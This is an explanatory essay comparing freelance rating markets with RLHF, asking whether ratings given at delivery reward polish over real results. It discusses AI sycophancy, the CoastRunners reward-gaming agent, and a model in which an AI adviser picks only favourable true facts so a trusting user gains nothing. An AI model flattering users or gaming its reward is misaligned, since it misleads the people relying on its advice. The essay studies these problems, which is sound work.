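# Do Markets Reward AI That Satisfies Clients or AI That Serves Their Real Interests?

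## What is the difference between a satisfied client and a well-served one?

Clients usually pay for work and rate it soon after they receive it, when they can see how it looks but often can't tell whether it will do what they bought it for. Economists have studied this gap since the early 1970s, mostly in markets for expert services such as car repair and medicine. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, face a similar problem because developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers. AI now does paid writing, design and marketing work, so both problems bear on whether commercial demand favors AI whose output pleases on quick inspection or AI that advances the client's own goals.

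Suppose a shop owner hires a freelancer to write twenty blog posts for her website. The posts arrive on time and read well. She likes them, pays, and leaves a five-star review, but six months later the shop has no new customers.

A client asked for twenty posts, received them, and approved them after reading them through. She wanted the posts to bring in customers, but she could not tell from reading them whether they would. This could happen without anyone cheating, since the writer may have had as much faith in the posts as she did.

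The *client's interest* is how far the work advances the goal the client bought it for, judged once the consequences are known. It covers only what the work contributed, since a shop may be empty despite good promotional posts (the council may have dug up the street) or full despite bad ones. *Approval at delivery* is the client's acceptance, rating or payment, given before anyone knows the consequences.

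A *proxy* is something people measure in place of what they want. A freelance platform, for example, records star ratings rather than useful results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) describes an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, which went round in circles and scored highly without ever finishing the race. *Selection* is the process by which sellers, products or AI models that score well on a signal gain work, money or further training. A misleading star rating does little damage if nobody consults it, but when it determines who gets the next job, sellers have a reason to produce whatever earns stars.

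### What a buyer can see, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good*, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they buy, but they learn the quality of an *experience good*, such as wine, only by using it (both examples are from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it.

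Economists have used "credence good" in two senses, and both matter for freelance work. In the first, the buyer does not know what she needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the driver cannot tell that the adjustment would have been enough. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, observe that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. In the second sense, the buyer knows what she wants but never finds out whether she got it. Dulleck and colleagues mention organic food and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods.

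Few products fall wholly into one class, so *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) suggests applying the labels to a good's attributes rather than to the whole good. A logo's colors and shapes, for example, are search attributes once there is a draft to look at, and a client who wants a handsome logo can judge one in a minute. But if she wants a logo that makes strangers remember the shop, she is buying something close to a credence good, since she will rarely be able to trace a sale to it.

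A blog post is more mixed. The owner can check the grammar and tone at once. Visits to the page are an experience attribute that takes time to observe. It is harder still to establish whether a visitor who later bought something did so because of the post, and a small shop may never know. Errors of fact are hard to classify because they are visible from the first day, but only to a reader who knows the subject or checks.

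Of the three, search engine optimization (SEO), the work of making a website easier to find through search engines, is most like car repair. Its results are slow to appear. Google explains in its *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* that some changes take effect within hours, others take several months, and some have no noticeable impact. Maile Ohye of Google put the usual wait at four months to a year, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Give SEOs 4-12 Months To See Positive Ranking Benefits* (2017). Harm can also be slow to appear. In *Do you need an SEO?*, its advice on hiring a consultant, Google warns that deceptive content could get a site removed entirely from its index.

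The SEO consultant, like the mechanic, often diagnoses the problem and then sells the fix. Chiu and Karni treat that bundling as one of the two features of a credence market, along with the customer's lack of expertise. The abuses that Dulleck and Kerschbamer list apply fairly easily to SEO. A consultant can undertreat by tidying page titles when the site needs rebuilding, overtreat by rebuilding a site that only needed new page titles, or overcharge by billing for changes nobody made.

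How much a service is a credence good also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Similarly, an experienced marketer can judge SEO work better than the shop owner can. To narrow that gap, she can ask the questions Google recommends: what results the consultant expects, over what period, and how the consultant will measure success. She could also agree to *outcome-based payment*, where the fee depends on a result measured later rather than on acceptance at delivery.

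### Sycophancy and learning from ratings

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (whether a model adopts the user's position) from praise (how favorably it rates the user or the user's work). *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) builds on a broader idea from Cheng and colleagues, the excessive preservation of a person's positive self-image, which also includes hedging and quietly accepting a doubtful premise. If the shop owner showed her posts to an AI assistant, it could agree that blogging always brings customers, call the posts superb, or polish the sentences without mentioning whether anyone searches for these topics. Sycophancy is different from ignorance, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only cases in which the model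 answers correctly when asked neutrally. The definition doesn't require a motive either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human flatterers, who seek some advantage, with AI systems, whose flattery comes from their design and from what their developers optimized.

One suspected source is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and in RLHF that reward comes from human judgment. People compare a model's answers, typically in pairs, and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind.

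People cannot rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers put a *reward model* in between: a second model that learns to predict human ratings, and whose scores then steer the training of the first. Fitting one takes an assumption about how ratings relate to what people value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality:

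P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected value to that person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option. The formula allows only for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, and errors from judging work before its consequences appear seem to be an example. If every rater sees how polished an answer is and none sees what happened when someone followed it, collecting more ratings gives a more precise measure of polish.

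Clients rate delivered work, and raters judge a model's answers, before they know the consequences. Both judgments feed a selection process, by directing work to freelancers and shaping the model's further training. If the parallel holds, evidence from freelance markets is relevant to AI, and vice versa. The alternative in each case is *hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

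The parallel is imperfect. The shop owner spends her own money and can decline to hire the writer again, whereas a paid rater usually has no stake in the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that raters in RLHF mostly do not report what they themselves would want as users. They instead make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well a response follows the instructions. This could make them better or worse judges than the owner. A rater working to a written standard of truthfulness may be harder to mislead than an owner who is proud of her new website, but the rater will never learn whether the response worked in practice, whereas the owner can see whether customers come.

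### Who decides what is in a client's interest?

Claims about a client's "real" interests can be criticized as paternalistic. The shop owner is an adult who read the posts, liked them and paid. On this view, nobody else is entitled to call her purchase a mistake, and people's choices are better evidence of what they want than a critic's theory of what they ought to want. Much of economics relies on inferring preferences from choices. Gabriel grants that such "revealed preferences" have advantages for AI too, because they are based on data an AI system can observe, and attending to them would help it avoid doing things that no one wanted.

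Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI could align with, and they differ in the shop owner's case. Her instructions were to write twenty posts, and her intention was to attract customers. Judging by her star rating, her revealed preference was for the posts she got. Her informed preference is what she would have ordered had she known how little they would do, perhaps five posts on other subjects, perhaps none. Her interest, in Gabriel's sense, is what is objectively best for her. That might be to close the shop and take a job with shorter hours, though she didn't hire a blog writer to decide that.

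People choose on the information they have, so their revealed preferences can differ from their interests. Gabriel notes that people sometimes prefer what harms them because they do not know it will, and that people used to little come to expect little. A client who has only ever bought mediocre copy may be content with more of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values by doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a bare preference records that someone ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons and values behind the ranking. The owner presumably gave five stars in part because she expected the posts to bring trade. Without that expectation, she probably would not have rated them so highly.

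A client's choices can also conflict over time. Suppose the owner praises the posts in January and declines to order more in July. Both choices are hers, so anyone who wants to defer to her has to decide which one to follow. The July choice rests on six more months of evidence, and waiting for it doesn't override her judgment.

A working answer to the charge of paternalism is to judge work by the client's own stated goal. This standard is narrower than Gabriel's objective interest and needs no theory of the good life. It is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account of helpfulness, which involves estimating a person's goals and then judging whether an action helped achieve them. It also leaves the decision with the client. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of the company's rules for its models' behavior, similarly states that models should help users make their own best decisions,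 work to understand their goals, and give critical feedback. A writer who warns the owner that the posts are unlikely to bring customers, and then writes them because she still wants them, has respected both her goal and her right to choose.

Clients often leave their goal unstated or have several, which makes the standard harder to apply. The owner may also have wanted a website that did not look abandoned, and twenty posts achieve that on the day they go up. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that people often treat goals as strategies for pursuing some further value, so a client can reach her goal and find it was the wrong one. The standard works best where the purchase itself makes the goal clear, as with SEO, which hardly anyone buys for its own sake.

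### The client who wants reassurance

Some clients want to be pleased. Suppose a man writes a memoir, mails fifty printed copies to his family, and then asks an AI assistant what it thinks of the book. He wants to hear that it was worth doing, and a warm reply that picks out what is good in it satisfies him. His wish for comfort is fairly harmless, and better information would not necessarily change it. Gabriel cites David Hume for the view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any kind of end.

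Suppose the shop owner asks for a second opinion on her twenty posts before she orders forty more, and says she only wants to hear that they are fine. Unlike the memoirist, she has a decision to make that depends on the answer. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the client would still want the reassurance after learning that the reviewer reassures everybody. The memoirist might, but the owner probably would not, because praise she would have received regardless can't help her decide whether to spend the money.

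That test will not settle every case. Someone can know that the money is at risk and the praise is automatic, and still want the praise. Flattery serves this client well by the standard of their own goal, and a critic who disagrees has to appeal to objective interests and accept the paternalism that involves. On a freelance platform, this sale would look just like the sale of the blog posts, since both would show a paid invoice and a five-star rating. High ratings for pleasing work are therefore evidence of a failing market only where something else shows that the buyers wanted more than to be pleased.

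## When does a market pay for the impression rather than the result?

Suppose the shop owner wants more than to be pleased and has to choose between two writers, Seller A and Seller B. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Seller A's posts score 9 out of 10 for appearance, which covers everything she can judge on a first reading, and 3 for substance, which covers whatever makes a post bring in customers. Seller B's posts score 6 and 8. Visitors like a well-written page, so appearance has some value of its own. If a post's value to her is 0.2 times appearance plus 0.8 times substance, Seller A's posts are worth 4.2 and Seller B's are worth 7.6.

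At delivery she has only an impression to go on, and it may pick up very little of the substance. Call the weight it gives to substance d:

approval = (1 − d) × appearance + d × substance

Seller A scores 9 − 6d and Seller B scores 6 + 2d, so B wins only when d exceeds 0.375. An owner whose impression matched her real interests would have a d of 0.8 and would easily choose B, but with a d of 0.1 she hires A.

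| | Appearance | Substance | Value to client | Approval at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 9 | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Seller B | 6 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

The threshold for d depends on how far apart the sellers are. A leads by 3 points on appearance and B leads by 5 on substance, so the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or 0.375. If B's substance score were only 4, B would still be the better choice, by 4.4 to 4.2, but would need a d above 0.75 to get the job. Choosing A in that case would lose the client only 0.2 points. At a d of 0.1, a seller needs nine extra points of substance to make up for one lost point of appearance, whereas by the client's own weights a quarter of a point would be enough.

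Some buyers will have learned the true value from their own past orders or from someone else's. Let r be their share of demand. If a platform averages everyone's scores into one ranking, that ranking gives substance a weight of d + r(0.8 − d), and B ranks first when this weight exceeds 0.375. With d at 0.1, r must exceed about 0.39. With d at 0.3, r must exceed only 0.15, so B needs far fewer experienced buyers to rank first when the other buyers are slightly better judges.

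The averaging matters because without a shared ranking, each buyer chooses alone. The informed buyers then hire B and the rest hire A, whatever r is, so the informed buyers' knowledge doesn't protect anyone else.

The example also assumes that appearance and substance conflict. They often go together, because a writer who takes care over sentences may also take care over facts. If the most polished seller is also the most useful, choosing by approval leads to the right seller at any value of d.

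### What makes buyers better judges

Expertise raises d. An experienced marketer reading the twenty posts might notice at once that nobody searches for those topics. Testing also raises d, because the buyer sees some of the consequences before the main purchase. The owner could publish two posts from each writer, wait, and then order the other eighteen. But a shop with thirty visitors a week will learn almost nothing from two posts, and the owner may lose more money by waiting than the posts cost.

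Repeat dealing, word of mouth and traceable results raise r. A client who orders every month has more chances to learn than one who buys a logo every ten years, and a client disappointed by one job may inspect the next more closely, which raises d. Repeat dealing also gives a seller writing January's posts a reason to think about winning July's order. All of this depends on clients being able to connect the result with the work. That is easier for an advertisement, where a shop can count the clicks that led to sales, than for a logo. If the shop's owner can't trace results to the work, she will base her second order and her advice to friends on the same first impression as her star rating.

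Growth can also hold r down. Suppose the number of jobs ever sold doubles every six months, and results take six months to appear. Half of all jobs are too recent for anyone to know how they turned out. If only half of the remaining clients trace their results, r is about 0.25, below the 0.39 that Seller B needs. Reputation therefore works less well in a new, fast-growing service, such as AI writing, than in an old one with the same clients.

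### Good sellers can leave or get worse

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how buyers' ignorance can drive good sellers away. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car) and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at one price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, so the average quality drops and the price drops with it.

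In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars below p will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2, and buyers will pay only three-quarters of p. So no cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

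In a freelance version, a careful post might take $200 of a writer's time and bring the client $240, while a quick one takes $50 and brings $60. If half the posts on offer are careful and clients can't tell which, they will pay at most $150. The careful writers then leave, and the price falls to $60 or less.

Akerlof's buyers, however, know how good the average car is and refuse to overpay, even though they can't judge a particular one. By contrast, the shop owner with a d of 0.1 pays Seller A a good price and wrongly believes she chose well. So the lemons model predicts low prices and missing trade, whereas the two-seller model predicts brisk trade in impressions rather than results. Because clients are happy in the two-seller model, their satisfaction isn't evidence that a market avoids this problem.

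Akerlof also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own work. A blog writer who never sees the traffic figures probably doesn't, but will still leave the market if careful work takes more hours than the price covers. Real markets also have defenses, including the guarantees, brand names and licenses that Akerlof discussed.

Sellers can also stay in the market and change how they work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), studied a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can therefore work better than performance pay if the worker will make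 a reasonable effort without a bonus.

This adds a second threshold to the two-seller example. At a d of 0.4, Seller B leads by 6.8 to 6.6. If B can then trade a point of substance for a point of appearance, the swap raises B's approval by 0.2 and lowers the value to the client by 0.6. B gains from such swaps as long as d is below 0.5. When d is between 0.375 and 0.5, the market therefore picks the better seller but also rewards that seller for giving clients less value.

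The pressure is weaker where doing one task well makes the other easier, as when research gives a writer something interesting to write about. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that the employer knows the measure is partial and can rely on it less. A single client can pay a freelance writer a flat fee, but the writer will still want five stars because the next job depends on a public rating. Still, plenty of writers do careful work that no client will notice because they would be ashamed not to.

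### When markets for expert services work

Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that a market needs at least one of two conditions to keep experts honest when they sell the fixes they recommend. Under *liability*, the expert can't get away with a service too small to fix the problem. Under *verifiability*, the customer can check which service the expert performed, though not whether she needed it.

Suppose a consultant spends $200 to tidy a site's page titles and $2,000 to rebuild the site. If clients can verify which job was done, the consultant can charge $500 for the first and $2,300 for the second. Both jobs then earn $300, so the consultant gains nothing by misdiagnosing the problem, and clients who understand this have a reason to prefer these prices to ones with a larger margin on rebuilding. If the consultant is instead liable for fixing the problem at a single price, the cheapest adequate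 fix is also the most profitable. If clients can't verify the work and the consultant isn't liable, the consultant can do the small job and bill for the large one. Clients who expect this will pay only what the small job is worth, and the market becomes much like Akerlof's.

The result also assumes that clients have similar needs, would pay similar amounts, and have the work done by whoever diagnosed the problem. Without those assumptions, some clients may get the wrong service or pay for two diagnoses.

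Liability is hard to establish in SEO because rankings take months to move and also move for reasons unrelated to the consultant. Verifiability does little for a buyer of twenty blog posts, who can confirm that all twenty arrived but can't tell from that whether they will work. The theory suits car repair better, since a driver soon notices if the car still won't start.

Verifiability also helped less in the laboratory than in theory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran an experiment with 936 participants and found that liability made these markets much more efficient, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not improve efficiency without liability. Letting sellers build reputations also made little difference, though reputations have far less time to form in a laboratory session than over a career.

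### Can a client buy the judgment she lacks?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that clients who can't judge the work often can't solve the problem by paying someone who can. An offer of money attracts both experts and pretenders, including some pretenders who sincerely believe in their own skill, and a buyer who can't recognize expertise can't reliably tell them apart. A buyer who hires an adviser to choose the expert still has to choose the adviser.

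Wentworth's sequel, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment in the world, but thousands of people claimed to have one, and he had no way to tell which one worked. In the two-seller example, this means his d was close to zero and he could not raise it by spending more.

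Readers of the sequel discussed ways around this. One suggested that a very rich buyer could fund many attempts at once and build institutions to evaluate them. That may suit a government paying for medical research, but a shop owner can't hire thirty writers to find a good one. Another reader pointed out that a billionaire who buys a cost-benefit analysis still has to judge whether it is any good. A third thought that earning money is a fair test of knowledge because it is hard to fake. An SEO consultant who has built a business on search traffic has passed a version of that test. But if clients pay for the impression of good work rather than for results, a consultant's income from clients measures skill at impressing them.

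A simpler reply to Wentworth is that people can often check what they could not make. President Kennedy could not have designed a moon rocket, but he could easily have recognized a successful landing. Wentworth's argument is strongest for credence attributes, which buyers struggle to judge even after purchase, and weak for search attributes, which they can check beforehand. How widely it applies depends largely on which kind most purchases involve.

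*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) presents this as Wentworth's main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who by Wentworth's account thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, to have flaws he would have paid to remove had he known about them. Because he didn't know, the flaws didn't affect what he bought, and the makers had no reason to fix them.

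One commenter answered that it is much easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth replied that a badly placed screen gives you a sore neck hours later, and you may never connect the two. By contrast, another commenter said that research into popular products had mostly turned up clever features that buyers don't notice. If that is common, something other than buyers' attention must be maintaining quality, possibly expert reviewers, regulation or engineers' pride in their work.

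Wentworth's most detailed example, in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds...* (2022), is a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose, and warm outdoor air seeps into the house to replace it. A second hose would largely prevent this. Of 104 reviews, only four gave one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the problem. He added that waiting would not help, since buyers who had not noticed the seepage would not notice it after a few years.

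Christiano replied that the loss of efficiency was probably about 25–30%, and that many people would accept it for a machine that is easier to set up. Government ratings only partly helped buyers. Wentworth pointed out in the same discussion that the US Department of Energy's formula puts 80% of its weight on a test in which outdoor air is just 3°F warmer than indoor air, when seepage hardly matters.

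Wentworth then ran a test and reported the results in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He had publicly predicted that a second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%. The increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high. But the room was 13°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so the machine didn't cause most of the difference he had measured. He reanalyzed the high-fan results against the room's temperature with the machine off, and found that the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two. By that measure, the second hose, which costs about $20 on a $300 to $500 machine, roughly doubled the cooling.

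He admitted that he had set aside the measure he had committed to, and that readers should be suspicious of the new one. A commenter objected that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is as cool as most people want, and that shops already sell two-hose machines to anyone who prefers them.

The reviews are good evidence that a flaw can go unmentioned in a highly rated product. They are weaker evidence that buyers would have paid to remove it, and one product chosen for its flaw can't show how common such flaws are. Wentworth's test is perhaps more telling. He understood the physics, owned the machine and hung thermometers all over the room, but his first attempt still measured mostly the wrong thing, and few clients will check a blog post that carefully.

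### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

Human consultants usually have some reason to care how a project turns out, if only because a success looks good on a résumé. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant that has no such reason. The user's payoff depends on what she does, what happens, and the cost of the conversation. The AI's payoff depends only on the conversation and the facts of the world. Its designers can reward it for accuracy, or even for how much its advice should help, but not for how well the user did.

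In their worked example, a user chooses between two products. Product A is safe and worth 0. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B is worth −1/4 on average (a quarter of 2, minus three-quarters of 1), so she buys A. The AI knows both features, can mention only one, and must tell the truth. Its payoff is how much that one fact, taken at face value, improves her prospects.

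If it mentions a good feature, B now appears to be worth 1/2, because the other feature is as likely to be good as bad. The AI earns 1/2. If it mentions a bad feature, she buys A, as she would have anyway, and the AI earns nothing. So it mentions a good feature whenever there is one. A user who understands this learns only that the two features are not both bad. Three equally likely cases remain, and B is worth 2 in one and −1 in the other two, which averages to 0. She does no better than if she had never asked, although everything the AI told her was true.

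The AI could serve the user well even if it mentioned only one feature. If it mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, it would steer her to B only when both features were good, and its advice would be worth 1/2 to her on average, as much as knowing everything. As things stand, a trusting user buys B in three cases out of four, expecting to gain 1/2 each time, but gains 0 on average. If she lost 1.2 instead of 1 on a bad purchase, she would lose on average by following the advice, yet she would still leave most conversations pleased with it.

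The result depends on how designers set the AI's payoff, and Immorlica and colleagues mention hindsight feedback as one alternative. The assumption that an AI sees only its conversation fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs a shop's website for months and can read the sales figures. The model also leaves out a conflict of interest that many human advisers have. Its AI gains nothing from whichever product the user buys, whereas an SEO consultant who recommends a rebuild usually hopes to be paid for it.

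### When polish becomes cheap

AI also reduces the effort needed to make a good impression. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, a professor writes references for students, half of them strong and half typical. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. A glowing letter takes the professor 4 units of effort, and in equilibrium the employer hires on two out of three such letters. When AI cuts the effort to 1 unit, the employer hires on only one in six, because professors would write glowing letters for everybody if more of them led to jobs. This hurts strong students and also the professor, whose expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3.

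Clients who took polished prose as a sign of care may lose the same sort of clue. But easy polish could also help Seller B. If AI raised both sellers to 9 for appearance, A would have no advantage left, and B would get the job at any d above zero. The choice would be easier for clients who could already see a little of the substance directly, but those who had been inferring it from the polish might no longer see any difference between the sellers.

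Their remaining option is to check the work, and checking may not get cheaper as fast as producing does. In a newsletter, Jack Clark quotes an economic model in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human attention, so verification becomes the limit on growth. Errors may also get harder to find. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that when AI does alignment research, optimization will concentrate its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers could then have a lower d even if they are as careful as before.

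*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that the money at stake offers some comfort, because evaluation problems hold up many kinds of valuable automation, which gives many people a reason to work on them. The essay adds that solutions may arrive too late, and that some work may be harder to evaluate than the work that funds the solutions.

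## What do ratings and hiring on freelance platforms measure?

Upwork and Fiverr are large online marketplaces where clients hire freelancers for writing, design, marketing and programming. Both companies set deadlines for accepting and rating work, which limit what a client can know when she accepts or rates it.

### How a job runs

On Upwork, the shop owner would first either post her job and read writers' proposals, or search profiles and invite a few writers to apply. A profile shows a writer's education, past jobs, portfolio, hourly rate, client reviews and description of their services. Of the Upwork contracts that Siddiq and Zhang (2026) collected for *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, 61% had a fixed price and the rest were hourly.

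For a fixed-price job, the client deposits money before the work begins, and Upwork holds it in escrow. She can fund the whole job or only the first milestone, a stage of the work with its own price, according to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?* Once the writer submits the posts, she has 14 days to approve them, request changes or pay less than the agreed amount. If she does nothing, Upwork treats the posts as approved and releases the money, according to its *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*. If she requests changes, she gets another 14 days once the writer submits the revised posts.

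To end the contract, the client has to complete a review form, where she can give one to five stars and add comments. If the writer ends it, the client has 14 days to leave a review. Neither sees the other's review until both have written one or the 14 days have passed, so neither can answer a bad review with another. Under Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*, the client can change her public review later only if the writer unlocks it, even if she finds out in July that January's posts brought no customers.

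Fiverr's deadlines for accepting work are shorter. The owner orders a listed service and sends her requirements, and the writer may show her a draft. After delivery, she has three days to accept the posts, ask for a revision or extend the review period by up to five days, which she can do more than once. If she does none of these, the order completes automatically, and she can no longer cancel it through Fiverr's dispute process. She then has 14 days to leave a public review, or 30 for programming and some kinds of digital marketing, including SEO. Fiverr asks her to rate the quality of the delivery, what the freelancer was like to work with, and value for money. It may also offer to draft her review with AI, based on the order and messages.

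| Stage | Upwork | Fiverr | What the shop owner can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Proposals, or a search of profiles | Order for a listed service | The writer's record and promises |
| Acceptance | 14 days, then automatic payment | 3 days unless extended, then automatic completion | Whether all twenty posts arrived and read well |
| Public rating | When she ends the contract, or within 14 days if the writer does | Within 14 days, or 30 for SEO | The same, and perhaps the first few visits |
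| Results | No set step | No set step | Whether customers came |

Short deadlines protect freelancers, who would otherwise wait months for money from clients who never reply. A writer also can't control the prices or opening hours of a client's shop, and may not want a rating that depends on them. But when work takes a long time to show results, the deadlines mean that a public rating records the client's approval at delivery. Google's Maile Ohye said SEO usually takes at least four months to show results, and even Fiverr's longer period for SEO ends well before then.

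Upwork's Job Success Score reflects some of what clients learn after a job ends, because it takes long-term client relationships into account as well as feedback. A client who orders more posts in July has probably had a chance to see how January's posts performed. A one-time purchase, such as a single logo, doesn't add this kind of information.

### Why so many sellers have five stars

Ratings are also an unreliable record of how pleased clients were at delivery. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large, unnamed online labor market. Its average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts rated five stars rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for short-term home rentals.

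Filippas and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the increase in ratings came from clients giving more stars for the same comments. The rest may reflect happier clients, because freelancers improved or the platform matched people better. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the client's words, then applied it to later reviews. Based on the words, the average should have risen from 3.96 to 4.25, but it rose to 4.86. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Written praise may have inflated too, in which case the true share is higher than two-thirds. One client, for example, called a freelancer's code the most impressive in the history of software development.

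For a time, the platform also asked clients privately whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other clients. About 15% said probably or definitely not, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the clients who privately said "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Hardly any clients gave a favorable answer in private and a poor rating in public. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, average private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

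Filippas and colleagues explain the difference by what a bad rating costs the person who gives it. In their model, a client who received bad work gives it a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c · Δw

Here b is the benefit the client gets from telling the truth, Δw is how much a bad rating reduces the freelancer's pay on the next job, and c is the share of that loss the client bears, which may take the form of guilt, a complaint or the freelancer's refusal to work with her again.

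In one illustration, half the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If every client is honest, a freelancer whose last rating was good has a 68% chance of doing good work next time. If only half of the disappointed clients are honest, the chance is 56%. If none are, it is 50%, the same as for a freelancer chosen at random. A freelancer whose last rating was bad has a 32% chance however many clients lie, because nobody in the model gives good work a bad rating.

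In March 2015 the platform began showing each freelancer's average private score, updating it only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. This helped to separate clients' guilt from their fear of retaliation. Clients who feared only retaliation could have stayed just as candid, but private scores rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale relative to what the written comments implied. This suggests that clients are reluctant to harm someone's prospects even anonymously, though the effect is small. Filippas and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that freelancers began telling clients how much the private scores now mattered.

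A bad rating can do a freelancer a lot of harm on Upwork. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the basic formula as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes, so a freelancer with nine successes and one failure scores 80%. Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score* calls 90% or more a strong score and says a score below 79% can make it harder to win work. Upwork's *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality* says the company blocks freelancers from taking new contracts if several clients are dissatisfied. These penalties may keep bad freelancers away from clients, but they also give kind clients more reason to rate generously.

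Upwork used to collect a private rating as well, asking clients how likely they were to recommend the freelancer to a friend or colleague. The market that Filippas and colleagues studied used the same question. Upwork has since removed the private rating because clients found two ratings confusing and slow to complete. According to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*, only public feedback now counts toward freelancers' scores. Freelancers can now see all the feedback that affects them, but Upwork has lost what was probably its more candid measure. Fiverr still collects a private satisfaction rating within 60 days of completion, but uses it only to measure quality internally.

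Even if ratings were candid, they would not necessarily measure the quality of the work. In the market that Filippas and colleagues studied, skills and quality made up 40% of a public score, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation made up the rest. A writer who earned three stars for skills and quality but five for everything else would score 4.2. Clients value someone who answers messages and meets deadlines, but a future client may read that score as a judgment of the writing.

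Inflated ratings can still be useful in large numbers, because a few missing complaints then matter less. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, modeled how buyers learn from biased ratings on eBay and estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But 25 transactions is a long record for a new freelancer, and a buyer can't judge a blog post as quickly as an eBay buyer can usually judge a camera.

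### Proposals after AI

When most freelancers have nearly five stars, a client has to choose on some other basis, such as the proposal. A proposal tailored to the shop's website was informative partly because it took effort to write, like the professor's glowing letters in the earlier example.

Suppose half the applicants are careful writers, and 80% of the careful ones tailor their proposals, compared with 20% of the rest. A tailored proposal then comes from a careful writer 80% of the time. If AI makes tailoring so easy that 90% of careful writers and 80% of the rest do it, that figure falls to 53%. These numbers are invented, but research on job applications has found changes in the same direction.

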